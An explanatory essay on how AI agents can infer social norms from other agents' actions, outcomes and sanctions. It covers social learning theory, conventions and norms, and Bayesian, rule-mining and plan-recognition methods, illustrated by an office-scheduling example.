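# How AI agents learn norms from the decisions and outcomes of humans and other agents

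## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn from others' decisions and outcomes?

Social learning is learning from what others do and what happens to them, rather than only from one's own trials. A new employee, for example, notices when colleagues go to lunch and what makes the manager frown, and within a few weeks behaves much like everyone else. An AI agent can in principle do the same. In this field, an agent is any person or program that observes a situation, chooses an action and bears some of the consequences. Such programs now book meetings, answer customers and write software, often in groups of people or other programs that already have settled ways of doing things. An agent that joins such a group without knowing its ways is a newcomer. Research on how a newcomer might learn them draws on psychology, the philosophy of social norms, the economics of law, and multi-agent systems,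 the branch of computer science that studies how multiple programs interact.

### Four records from an office

Suppose a company in London installs a program to schedule its meetings. The program can read the shared calendar and the chat channel, but nobody has told it anything about the customs of the office. What it has to learn from is a stock of records. A record is one observed case, made up of the situation, the action someone took, the outcome, and any sanction. A sanction is any response that makes a behaviour costly, from a frown or a silence to a fine or exclusion from the group. Here are four invented records:

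| Situation | Action | Outcome | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client in Tokyo wants to discuss a contract | Priya books the call for 8 a.m. | The client attends and signs | None |
| The weekly project review is due at 10:00 | Tom opens the meeting at exactly 10:00 | Tom sits alone until the others join at 10:05 | None |
| The quarterly budget needs approval | Marta books a meeting for Friday at 3 p.m. | The budget passes | Two colleagues decline without a reason; a third writes "On a Friday?" |
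| The company's web shop goes down on a Friday | Lee calls a meeting for 3 p.m. | The shop is back by five | None |

The table holds evidence about what others do, how it turns out for them, and how the group reacts. These can conflict, as when Marta's meeting succeeded but annoyed people. A program that looked only at outcomes would treat Friday afternoon as a fine time for budget meetings. If it instead only counted actions over a year of calendars, it would find that almost nobody meets on Friday afternoons, and might then not schedule Lee's emergency meeting. Together, the two cases suggest a more useful contextual decision rule, meaning a rule about which action to take in which kind of situation. Here, the rule is to hold no meetings on Friday afternoon unless something has broken.

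Four records are far too few to establish that, and the two colleagues who declined may have had unrelated reasons. To interpret the table correctly, the program has to detect that a sanction occurred, identify which behaviour provoked it, such as the choice of day, hour or budget, and adjust. This ability is called normative competence. Some researchers argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, depends on it, and others have begun to test language-model agents for it.

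### Learning by watching, and the alternatives

The idea that people learn from seeing others rewarded or punished comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Learning theories of the time mostly explained behaviour by the consequences a person had directly experienced. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that learning only this way would be laborious and often dangerous. Nobody teaches swimming or driving by rewarding pupils' successful random attempts, because a mistake could kill them, and it is hard to see how a child could learn to speak grammatically if parents only rewarded correct utterances when they happened to occur.

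Bandura called the alternative vicarious reinforcement, a change in an observer's behaviour that comes from seeing what follows other people's actions. It works partly because those outcomes show the observer which actions the group is likely to approve. This information depends on the setting, since behaviour accepted in a nightclub may be censured in a church. The absence of a punishment can also be informative if the observer expected one. Lee's empty sanction cell is informative because Marta's is full, but Priya's is much less so because the observer had little reason to expect a sanction.

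Bandura breaks observational learning into four processes. The observer must attend to the relevant features of the behaviour, retain them in some symbolic form, have the component skills to reproduce them, and have a motive to do so. Because motive is a separate process, an observer can learn a behaviour without performing it. This distinction also applies to machines. A scheduling program could learn that the office dislikes Friday meetings and still book them if its designers had rewarded it only for getting budgets approved. Other parts of the theory apply less easily. Bandura also explains vicarious reinforcement by the emotions that another person's pain or pleasure arouses in the observer, but a scheduling program can use information about other people's outcomes without having such emotions.

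Three other ways of training a program are easy to confuse with social learning. One is individual trial and error, in which the program acts, receives a reward or penalty, and comes to favour actions that earn rewards. The scheduling assistant, if trained this way, would have to irritate its colleagues on many Fridays before it stopped. In *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) distinguished learning by doing, by observing and by communicating, and criticised most simulations of how norms emerge in simple games for using only learning by doing.

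In imitation learning, a designer picks an expert, collects demonstrations, and trains the program to choose what the expert would choose in the same situation. The basic method can do without the outcome and sanction columns because the designer has already judged the expert worth copying. Tom and Marta are colleagues going about their work whom no one has vetted in this way, and some of what they do is a mistake. A social learner therefore has to decide whom to copy and when, though it can also learn from their mistakes.

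Most chatbots are trained on human feedback. People compare answers that a model has produced, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that score well. In Bandura's terms this is direct experience, because the ratings apply to the model's own answers. A low rating resembles a sanction, but it comes from someone the developer asked for a judgement, usually someone outside the group where the model will later work, who is unlikely to know that group's norms.

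### Regularities, conventions and norms

From Priya's early call, the newcomer can learn a mere regularity, not a convention. Everyone in the office who deals with Tokyo calls in the morning because the client has gone home by the London afternoon, and each of them would do so whatever the others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) makes the same point by contrasting driving on the right, which is a convention, with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but no one would call conventions.

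Tom ran into a convention, a regularity that people follow because others follow it, whether or not anyone punishes deviation. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve a coordination problem in a group. They are arbitrary because something else would have served equally well. The office, for example, could have settled on ten o'clock sharp. People can also form a convention without agreeing on it, as in David Hume's eighteenth-century example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's account arguably still the received view, but argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves.

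A norm is a group's shared standard of permitted or required behaviour, upheld by its members' reactions to violations. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) distinguishes social norms from conventions by people's expectations. It defines an empirical expectation as the belief that enough of the relevant group conforms, and a normative expectation as the belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform and may sanction those who do not. People follow a convention on condition that they have the empirical expectation, and a social norm on condition that they have both.

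A little game theory shows why the second expectation matters. Suppose everyone in a population greets others by bowing, and each person gets a payoff of 1. If one person offers a hand instead, that person gets 0 and everyone else gets 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. The others lose almost nothing, so they have no reason to punish the person who deviated, just as nobody scolded Tom.

Suppose two colleagues each have to keep a calendar up to date. Each would most like to skip the chore while the other does it. Their second choice is for both to do it, their third is for neither to, and their last is to do it alone. Skipping is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both skip and both calendars go out of date, which is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Bicchieri, a norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Doing the chore together becomes the best outcome, and skipping while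 the other works drops from best to third best because sanctions follow. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both do the chore and one in which neither does. To decide how to act, a newcomer therefore has to know whether people are following the rule as well as that it exists.

Observing behaviour does not always reveal whether a norm is in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that a purely behavioural definition could not distinguish a shared rule of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. It also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of northern Uganda, hunted alone to avoid having to share a kill. A log of their conduct would show no sharing, yet hunting alone for this reason makes sense only if a norm of sharing was in force.

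Behaviour can mislead in the opposite direction too. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a norm but see everyone else complying and infer that the others approve. Each member therefore complies, which the others take as further evidence of approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The London office's calendar would look the same even if half the staff would be glad of a Friday meeting.

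Even sanctions do not clearly separate norms from conventions. Bicchieri imagines two people who agree on a signalling code and then set a fine for using the wrong one. She argues that whether the code becomes a norm depends on why they stick to it, and that it remains a convention if they do so because they want to communicate. An outside observer sees the same signals and fines either way. The difference hardly matters for the next meeting, since the program should follow the code in both cases, but it matters once the group begins to change. People will drop a convention when they expect others to drop it, but to drop a norm they must also believe that nobody will punish them for it.

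### Norms as classification and enforcement

In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask how a community with no police could keep order. They answer that the group shares a way of classifying behaviour as wrongful or not, and its ordinary members punish wrongful behaviour through disapproval, boycott or ostracism.

Their model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can cheat on a delivery and save the cost of making the goods. Say the price is 100, the cost is 55, and a sale in the next period is worth 0.9 of a sale today. Cheating one buyer gains the seller 55. If that buyer stays away for one period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, and cheating still pays. If both buyers stay away the loss is 81, and it does not. In general, with price *P*, cost *c* and discount factor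 δ, a boycott works only when both buyers join it if

δ*P* / (1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P* / (1 + 2δ),

which for these figures means a cost between about 47 and 64.

So the buyers have to punish the same acts, which is hard because each judges by private standards that the other cannot reconstruct. One might call a delivery two days late a breach, while the other puts it down to bad weather. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the group needs a shared classification, which they write as a function that takes a full description of a case (who, when, what quality, what the parties had said) and returns 0 or 1. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court can supply it. The order is legal if an identifiable body chooses the classification deliberately. In a spontaneous order, the classification results from how people deal with one another, as the Friday rule did.

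A buyer who joins a boycott gives up a useful purchase, so buyers need a reason to punish. In the model, they punish to maintain each other's belief that joint punishment is worthwhile. If one buyer lets a wrong pass, the other infers that it no longer is, and deterrence collapses.

This account is useful to someone designing a learning agent because it sets a definite target. From a description of a case, the agent has to predict how the group classifies it and whether members will act on that classification. The two can differ, since many staff handbooks forbid private phone calls that nobody minds. The account also gives sanctions two roles, which are to penalize the offender and to inform everyone watching. Andrighetto and colleagues reserve the word "sanction" for a penalty that also communicates the norm, and call other penalties punishment. Marta could have blamed the two silent refusals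 on full diaries, but the message "On a Friday?" made clear what she had done wrong.

Still, the model is much simpler than a real office. Everyone sees every delivery, and the system collapses if a single buyer fails to punish. Bicchieri also objects generally to explaining compliance by fear of penalties, because she thinks people mostly follow norms as default rules, without considering what would happen if they didn't. If she is right, the norms people follow most reliably will produce the fewest sanctions, and a newcomer that waits to see someone punished will learn those norms most slowly.

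### Why designers do not simply write the rules down

Designers commonly coded norms directly into an agent's decision system as pairs of a condition and an action, according to *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011), a survey of multi-agent research at the time. This works well when one designer controls all the agents and the setting doesn't change. Written rules also have the advantage that people can read and check them.

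Human groups have many norms, most of which nobody has stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Few people could give the right distance or volume as a number, but they notice at once when somebody gets it wrong. Similarly, the London staff might well leave the Friday rule out of a list of their office's rules.

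The rules also vary between groups. Hollander and Wu note that a large population may contain smaller groups that reject its norms and keep their own. A language model learns a good deal of general office etiquette from its training text, but that text is unlikely to cover the customs of a particular accounts department. Rules can change within a few years, as they did for smoking in public. A list that was correct when the agent was installed therefore becomes outdated, and this can happen without anyone announcing it.

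Finally, norms can conflict. A theatre audience is expected to keep quiet, but if someone falls ill, a neighbour may shout for a doctor. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a man enrols in a class that a woman teaches. He is a full professor and she is an assistant professor, he is her uncle, they come from different cultures, and she may have promised him something beforehand. Each fact brings in another norm. Andrighetto and colleagues list several possible rules for settling such conflicts, such as preferring the newer norm, the less restrictive one, or the one that favours the weaker party. But these rules give different answers, and they note that such a rule works only if the group knows it and consents to it. A newcomer would therefore also have to learn which rule the group accepts.

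## How can an agent infer a norm by watching others?

The scheduling program in the London office has to work out from its records that people there avoid meetings on Friday afternoon. Researchers have proposed several methods for doing this, most of which produce an explicit rule that a person can read and correct. The methods below date from 2010 to 2024, and researchers tested them in small simulated worlds, such as a restaurant, a travel network and an apple orchard. Researchers still treat them as the standard options. The literature review in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists rule mining and Bayesian updating among the ways to detect norms.

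The methods differ mainly in what they use as evidence. A learner can look at how people react to an action, at which actions people choose or avoid, or at both.

### Searching the events before a sanction

The clearest sign of a norm is that someone gets told off. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes a learner that uses this sign. In a simulated park, some agents drop litter, and others sanction them by yelling or shaking their heads. The learner records every event it sees, such as A eating, A littering, B moving and B sanctioning A. When a sanction occurs, it extracts the few events that came just before. Once it has enough of these episodes, it searches them for recurring actions using association-rule mining, a technique retailers use to find products that are often bought together. If littering precedes nearly every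 sanction, "do not litter" becomes a candidate norm.

Obligations are harder to find, because the sanction follows something that did not happen. When a waiter scolds a customer for leaving no tip, the log shows only that the customer ordered, ate, paid and left. A version of the method from 2010 compares episodes that ended in a scolding with episodes that did not. Suppose every scolded customer paid and then left. The learner looks for the same two actions among customers who were not scolded and finds that they all tipped in between, so "tip after paying" becomes a candidate obligation.

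The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who scolded non-tippers some of the time. The learner picked out tipping as the sole candidate norm in 5% of attempts when it examined only the last event before each scolding, and in 85% when it examined the last five. In one simulation, the waiters stopped scolding at step 300. The agents began to drop the norm around step 400, and none of them held it by step 500. The waiters resumed scolding at step 600, and every agent had recovered the norm by step 850.

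It is less clear whether the agents were right to drop the norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions can disappear either because nobody enforces the norm any more or because everybody follows it. A learner that drops the norm in the second case will discover its mistake when someone scolds it.

Frequency alone also fails to show what caused a sanction. In the restaurant, paying precedes every scolding because everybody pays. The learner therefore ends by asking a nearby agent whether its best candidate is a norm. It could have asked for all the norms at the start, but the answer might be long and mostly irrelevant, and the other agent might lie. A learner with a shortlist can ask a narrow question and is somewhat harder to fool, although the other agent can still lie about that one norm.

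The method's more serious weakness is that it learns nothing unless people break the rules. In a restaurant where everyone tips, no waiter scolds anyone, so the learner has no episodes to search.

### Learning from what people avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented in 2013) considers a group in which everyone complies with the norms. The learner looks for actions that people could have taken but didn't. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although it would be a good place to change, there may be a ban on passing through it.

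To ask this question, the learner needs a plan library, a stock of known ways to carry out each task, broken down into smaller tasks. A program called a plan recogniser uses the library to work out which goal an observed agent is pursuing. A planner then lists the other ways in which the agent could have reached that goal. For every journey it observes, the learner does three things:

1. It removes everything the traveller did from its list of possible prohibitions, because it takes for granted that nobody breaks a norm.
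2. It adds to that list whatever appears in the alternative plans but not in the actual journey, unless it has already seen somebody do it for the same kind of task.
3. It keeps as possible obligations only the steps that have occurred in every journey of that kind so far.

To an agent that has watched only one journey, nearly everything the traveller did looks obligatory. Watching more journeys rules out some of these apparent obligations, because different travellers do different things. Oren and Meneguzzi tested an early version of this method in a simulated road network whose norms required or banned certain junctions and turns. The method recovered the norms when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had seen few journeys.

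A single violation is enough to mislead this learner permanently, because if one traveller skips an obligatory step, the learner removes that obligation from its list and cannot restore it. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore added a version that counts the observations for and against each candidate norm and accepts it when the ratio passes a threshold. In a later paper they co-wrote, they judged that this version needed too much memory to be practical in a domain of any reasonable size.

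People also avoid things for reasons unrelated to norms. Drivers may stay off a road because it is full of potholes. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost will produce false prohibitions, and that some of the apparent obligations may be informal conventions or just the best way to get something done. Likewise, Friday afternoons in the London calendar might be empty only because everyone likes to finish work early. This learner can't tell such a habit from a norm because it never looks at sanctions.

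### Weighing both kinds of evidence

In 2016 researchers from both lines of work joined forces. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, let a learner use violations and compliance together. Their agents travel through a network of points, and the norms say which points a traveller must or must not visit. A norm can take six forms, which also fit many everyday rules:

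| Form | Meaning | An invented office example |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(*n*) | Visit *n* at some point | Enter every meeting in the shared calendar |
| never(*n*) | Do not visit *n* | Hold no meetings on Friday afternoon |
| next(*c*, *n*) | After *c*, go straight to *n* | After a client call, write up the notes at once |
| not next(*c*, *n*) | After *c*, do not go straight to *n* | Do not go from a budget meeting directly into a client call |
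| eventually(*c*, *n*) | After *c*, visit *n* at some later point | After borrowing the projector, return it |
| never(*c*, *n*) | After *c*, do not visit *n* again | After the accounts close, make no more entries |

The learner lists every norm of these forms that the network allows and keeps a running score for each. The score is the odds of the norm, meaning how probable it is compared with the hypothesis that there is no norm at all. Odds of 3 mean that the norm is three times as probable as no norm. When the learner observes new data *D*, it updates the odds of a norm *H* by Bayes' theorem:

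O(*H* | *D*) = O(*H*) × p(*D* | *H*) / p(*D* | no norm)

The fraction compares how well the two hypotheses predict what happened. Using odds lets the learner score each norm separately, even when norms overlap. For example, if an agent at point *a* can only go to *b* or *c*, a ban on going to *b* has the same effect as a duty to go to *c*.

To calculate the fraction for sanctions, Cranefield and colleagues use three probabilities. The first, p_obs, is the chance that somebody notices a violation, and p_sanc is the chance that a violation, once noticed, draws a sanction. The third, p_pun, is the chance that somebody punishes a traveller at a given step for a reason unrelated to any norm, such as malice. If a step violates the norm in question, then

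p(sanction) = p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

p(no sanction) = (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc)

If the step violates nothing, the two probabilities are p_pun and 1 − p_pun. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent causes produces a sanction.

Suppose the scheduling program gives the rule "no meetings on Friday afternoon" odds of 0.1, a violation draws a visible sanction with probability 0.3 (the product of p_obs and p_sanc), and unrelated punishment has a probability of 0.01. Marta then books her budget meeting for Friday afternoon, and a colleague writes "On a Friday?" The probability of a sanction was 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.307 if the rule exists and 0.01 if it does not. The ratio is 30.7, so the odds rise from 0.1 to 3.07.

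Over the next few weeks, three more Friday meetings take place and no one comments. Each has a probability of 0.99 × 0.7 if the rule exists and 0.99 if it does not, so each multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.7. After three meetings the odds are about 1.05, which is roughly even again. One of the three might be Lee's emergency meeting, which counts against the rule because the rule as written has no exception for emergencies.

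With these settings, it takes almost ten violations that nobody objects to to cancel the evidence from one sanction. This number depends heavily on how often people complain for no good reason. If colleagues complained about one meeting in ten regardless of the day, the same remark to Marta would multiply the odds of the rule by only 3.7, and the program would still give the rule a probability below 50%.

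An agent that learns only from sanctions gets no evidence from people who comply, because it gives a step that breaks no rule the same probability whether or not the rule exists. To learn from compliance, Cranefield and colleagues adapt the idea of comparing plans. They assume that the agent being watched first decides whether to respect the norm. If it does, it picks at random from the plans that reach its goal and comply, and if not, from all the plans that reach its goal. Suppose that a meeting would fit equally well into any of the ten half-days of the week, and that people choose to respect the norm 90% of the time. If the Friday rule exists, it leaves nine permitted slots, and the probability of any one of them is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.11. Without the rule it is 0.10. Each meeting in a permitted slot therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.1. Twenty such meetings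 multiply the odds by almost seven, so a program could come to suspect the rule from the calendar without ever seeing anyone scolded.

The full method multiplies the odds by both factors. With 90% compliance, the choice of a Friday slot is ten times less likely if the rule exists, so Marta's sanctioned meeting raises the odds by a factor of about 3 instead of 31. With 99% compliance, the meeting would lower the odds to less than a third of their previous value, because hardly anyone would have booked that slot if the rule existed. The learner therefore needs to know the rate of compliance, which a newcomer is unlikely to know.

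In their experiments Cranefield and colleagues supplied the figures. They set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01, so almost every violation drew a sanction, a far stricter regime than most offices have. The network had 35 points, which allowed 1,932 possible norms, and seven of these were in force. The learner adopted the highest-scoring norms, usually 18 of them, even if some were less probable than no norm. Precision is the percentage of the learner's own plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the percentage of truly compliant plans that the learner still considers open to it. After 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs, the three approaches compared as follows:

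| Chance that observed agents ignore the norms | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Rule mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods did badly because they inferred norms that ruled out nearly every compliant plan. Plan recognition inferred 25 to 27 norms in a world that had seven. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favored their own method, because the real norms all had one of the six forms it uses.

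The Bayesian results also look less impressive on their own, since precision of 65% means that about one plan in three still breaks a norm. In the group where almost everyone complied, precision hardly moved between the first observation and the twentieth, from 63% to 65%, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner mostly found out that more actions were allowed. A newcomer that learned this way would stop being needlessly cautious, but it would still break norms about as often as it did at the start.

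### Searching a language of rules

A computer can handle a list of 1,932 candidates, but no finite list covers all real norms, which have conditions within conditions and exceptions to those. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of instructions for building norms out of parts. A norm may be an obligation or a prohibition, an obligation may have a condition, and that condition may contain another, to any depth. Each choice has a probability, and together these give every possible norm a prior probability, which is the learner's belief in it before seeing any evidence. The possibility that there is no norm gets half of the total, and longer norms get less than shorter ones. If two norms explain the observations equally well, the learner therefore prefers the shorter one.

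Since the learner cannot score infinitely many norms, it explores them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a kind of guided random walk. It starts from a randomly generated norm. At each step, it replaces part of the current norm with a newly generated piece and compares the two versions by their prior probability and how well they explain the observations, with a correction for how easily the walk can get from one to the other. If the new version comes out ahead, the learner moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability that shrinks as the new version gets worse, or stays where it is. Occasional moves to a worse norm keep the walk from getting stuck. Over a long enough walk, the share of time spent at each norm approaches the probability of that norm given the evidence.

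Cranefield and Dhiman tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves five blocks of different colours and shapes into three zones. The robot followed one norm, which the learner did not know. After placing a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could also go to zone 3. Nobody sanctioned the robot, so the learner could infer the norm only from the robot's choices. When a triangular block follows a red one that went to zone 1, a robot that obeys the norm always chooses zone 2, while an unconstrained robot does so one time in three. Seeing the robot choose zone 2 in this situation is therefore moderately good evidence for the norm.

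The researchers varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from never to 55% of the time. A learner that adopted the norm its walks had visited most often had a precision between 77% and 98%, and a recall between 88% and 98%. The learner did not always have the right norm, but a wrong one was often good enough for acting acceptably in this one task. When the robot ignored the norm in at least a quarter of its runs, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation of its behaviour.

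On the older travel problem, the walk did not clearly improve on scoring the whole list. When agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, its precision was slightly better (68%) but its recall was worse (90%). When they ignored the norms 30% of the time, it was worse on both. However, the walk can also search among rules that are too numerous to list.

The method is less good at estimating how confident the learner should be. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten walks from different starting points and measured how well they agreed. Their measure should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The walks had therefore not settled, and the time they spent at each norm was a poor estimate of its probability. This would be a drawback for an agent that must decide whether it is sure enough to act or should ask first. The test was also small, with a single norm and three trials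 at each setting.

### Assuming that everyone shares the same norms

If one diner carries a tray across the cafeteria to return it, an observer cannot tell whether a norm requires this or the diner just likes tidiness. If a dozen diners with different tastes all do so, a shared norm becomes the better explanation. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposed that people reason this way. In its experiment, 200 Americans read two short illustrated stories, one in which a diner leaves a tray behind and one in which a pedestrian drops a piece of paper. In each story, an onlooker then either objects or keeps quiet. Participants judged a norm less likely after the violation and more likely again after the objection, as a Bayesian model predicts.

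In the model that Tan and Ong favoured, norms affect both what people want and what they do. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgements. This supports the general idea more than the particular model. For the tray story, a model with personal desires and no norms had the same correlation, although it did clearly worse on littering. Many participants were also sure that the norms existed before anyone in the story had done anything, so they had little left to learn from what the characters did.

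Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built the same assumption into artificial agents. They started from Markov games, the standard mathematical description of several agents acting in one environment. At each step every agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action. The actions together determine the next state, and each agent receives a reward. A norm-augmented Markov game adds a set of possible norms. Each norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history *h*, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and returns 1 if the norm has been violated and 0 if it has not. This is close to the shared classification of Hadfield and Weingast, except that every agent now has only a belief about what the classification is. An agent's adjusted reward is

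R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(*h*)

where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν) is its current belief in a norm, C(ν) is the cost it attaches to breaking that norm, and the sum runs over all the possible norms. An agent that half believes in a rule therefore feels half the cost of breaking it. In practice this sum is awkward to plan with, so Oldenburg and Tan's agents either obey every norm whose probability passes a threshold or draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and obey those for a while.

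An agent can infer a norm by working out what others would sensibly do if the norm were in force and comparing this with what they do. The learner assumes that others are more likely to take an action the better it serves their interests under that norm. Suppose the learner sees a hungry agent walk past a ripe apple on somebody else's land. Leaving the apple makes little sense without a norm but is sensible if there is a rule against taking other people's apples, so the learner becomes more confident that the rule exists.

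In Oldenburg and Tan's method, the learner assumes that everyone else already knows a single set of norms for certain. This is often false, since some of the others may also be new, but the calculation would be far harder if the learner had to estimate what each of them believes the norms to be. The assumption also lets the learner combine its observations of everyone into one set of beliefs.

The test environment was adapted from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. Agents eat apples, which are worth 1 each. The apples grow back more slowly when the agents have picked an area nearly bare or when the nearby river is dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, two prohibitions and three obligations. One obligation required agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps. It considered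 68 possible norms, gave each an initial probability of 5%, and adopted a norm when its probability reached 95%.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, in which agents pick up habits from rewards and sanctions, takes millions of steps to learn norms. The newcomer's main failure was the rule that farmers must pay the cleaner, in which its average belief ended at only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay, and often failed. The newcomer took these missed payments as evidence that the rule did not exist, when the rule was actually hard to obey.

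It also adopted many rules that nobody was following. On average, a quarter of the way through, it had found 25% of the real rules, and 47% of the rules it had adopted were real. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of its adopted rules were real. When just one norm was in force, that final 32% fell to 6%. These are percentages of rules, so they are not comparable with those of Cranefield and colleagues, which are percentages of plans.

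Some of the extra norms were harmless. An agent that cleans the river at 30% dirt loses nothing by also believing that it should clean at 40%. The newcomer learned such duplicates because it updated its belief in each norm separately, without considering whether another norm already explained the same behaviour. Other errors could do damage. Some newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. An agent that believed this would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

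Norms also have to outlast the individuals who follow them. To study this, Oldenburg and Tan ran groups of six agents, two in each role, and regularly replaced the oldest with a newcomer that knew none of the norms. Each group started with three experienced agents. The prohibition on picking an area too bare survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a prohibition from all five other agents, but could learn its role's duties only from the one other agent that shared the role. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the set of norms they would obey, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through and newcomers had even less to observe. This second cause comes from how these agents handle uncertainty, so the result does not show that obligations in general are this fragile.

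In a further experiment, three agents began without any norms and still converged on shared ones, because each tried out rules and treated the others' trials as evidence of norms. Many of the resulting norms were arbitrary, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Arbitrary norms are enforced, or at least followed, but have no direct effect on welfare.

None of these groups used sanctions. The agents obeyed because Oldenburg and Tan had given them an internal penalty for breaking a norm, which for each prohibition equaled the value of one apple. A designer can build such a penalty into a scheduling program but not into the people who work with it, who may stop following a norm once they notice that nobody enforces it.

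### What the learner has to know beforehand

Every one of these learners starts with a good deal of knowledge that a real newcomer would have to get from somewhere:

| Method | Does it need to recognise sanctions? | What must it know about other agents' aims? | Which rules can it consider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule mining | Yes | Nothing | Sequences of actions it can already name |
| Plan recognition | No | Their goals and possible plans | Duties and bans on known tasks and states |
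| Bayesian odds | Only for half of its evidence | Their goals, possible plans and rate of compliance | A finite list, built from six forms |
| MCMC sampling | Not in the robot task | The task, the permitted moves and the rate of compliance | Anything its grammar can generate |
| Norm-augmented Markov games | No | Their rewards and how they plan | A finite list, 68 rules in the experiments |

Sanctions are easy to recognise in a simulation, where they are labelled events. In the office, two colleagues declined Marta's invitation without giving a reason, and nothing in the calendar marks this as disapproval. Savarimuthu and colleagues call recognising sanctions a difficult problem and leave it to another part of the agent. The method of Cranefield and colleagues allows for punishments unrelated to norms, but it also requires a clear signal of punishment. The signal must also come immediately,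 whereas an annoyed colleague may not react until the next staff meeting.

The program needs to know people's goals because avoiding an option is evidence of a norm only if the option was otherwise attractive. If the program wrongly assumes that Friday at 3 p.m. suits everyone as well as any other time, it will mistake an ordinary preference for a norm. It can find out train times and school hours, but it is unlikely ever to know all of its colleagues' reasons. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that, without better information, an agent may have to assume that others are like itself. This assumption is risky for the program because it doesn't share some human reasons for avoiding a time, such as wanting to get home to family.

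The range of rules a learner can consider sets the firmest limit on what it can infer. If its vocabulary includes days and hours but not emergencies, it can never infer the exception that explains Lee's meeting, however many records it has. A grammar widens the range, but somebody still has to choose the words. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could help by proposing plausible norms for the learner to test or by judging whether behaviour complies with a norm written in plain English. Language models can also infer norms in words by themselves, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that they learn mostly from sanctions on their own actions and make little use of what happens to others.

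## How do agents learn rules that depend on the situation?

Rule mining and Bayesian inference are methods for finding norms that a group already has. In other research, agents learn how to act from the payoffs and reactions that follow their own actions, and a shared rule forms as they learn. The first experiments used a single, unchanging situation. In later ones, the right action depends on the place, the people involved and the urgency, so an agent can learn an exception along with the rule.

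### Drivers who learn from changing partners

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) proposed a model in which agents repeatedly play a simple game with changing partners, and each agent learns only from its own games. Sen and Airiau wanted to know whether the whole population would settle on one way of playing when several would work equally well.

A typical example is which side of the road to drive on. In the version that Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007) describe in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, two drivers meet and each chooses left or right. Each gets 4 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. The drivers cannot tell one another apart or see anyone else's games. If a share *q* of the drivers keeps left, the average payoffs are

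left: 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1

right: 4(1 − *q*) − *q* = 4 − 5*q*

When the drivers are evenly split, keeping left and keeping right each have a payoff of 1.5. If slightly more than half happen to keep left, keeping left has the higher payoff, so more drivers learn to do it and the gap widens.

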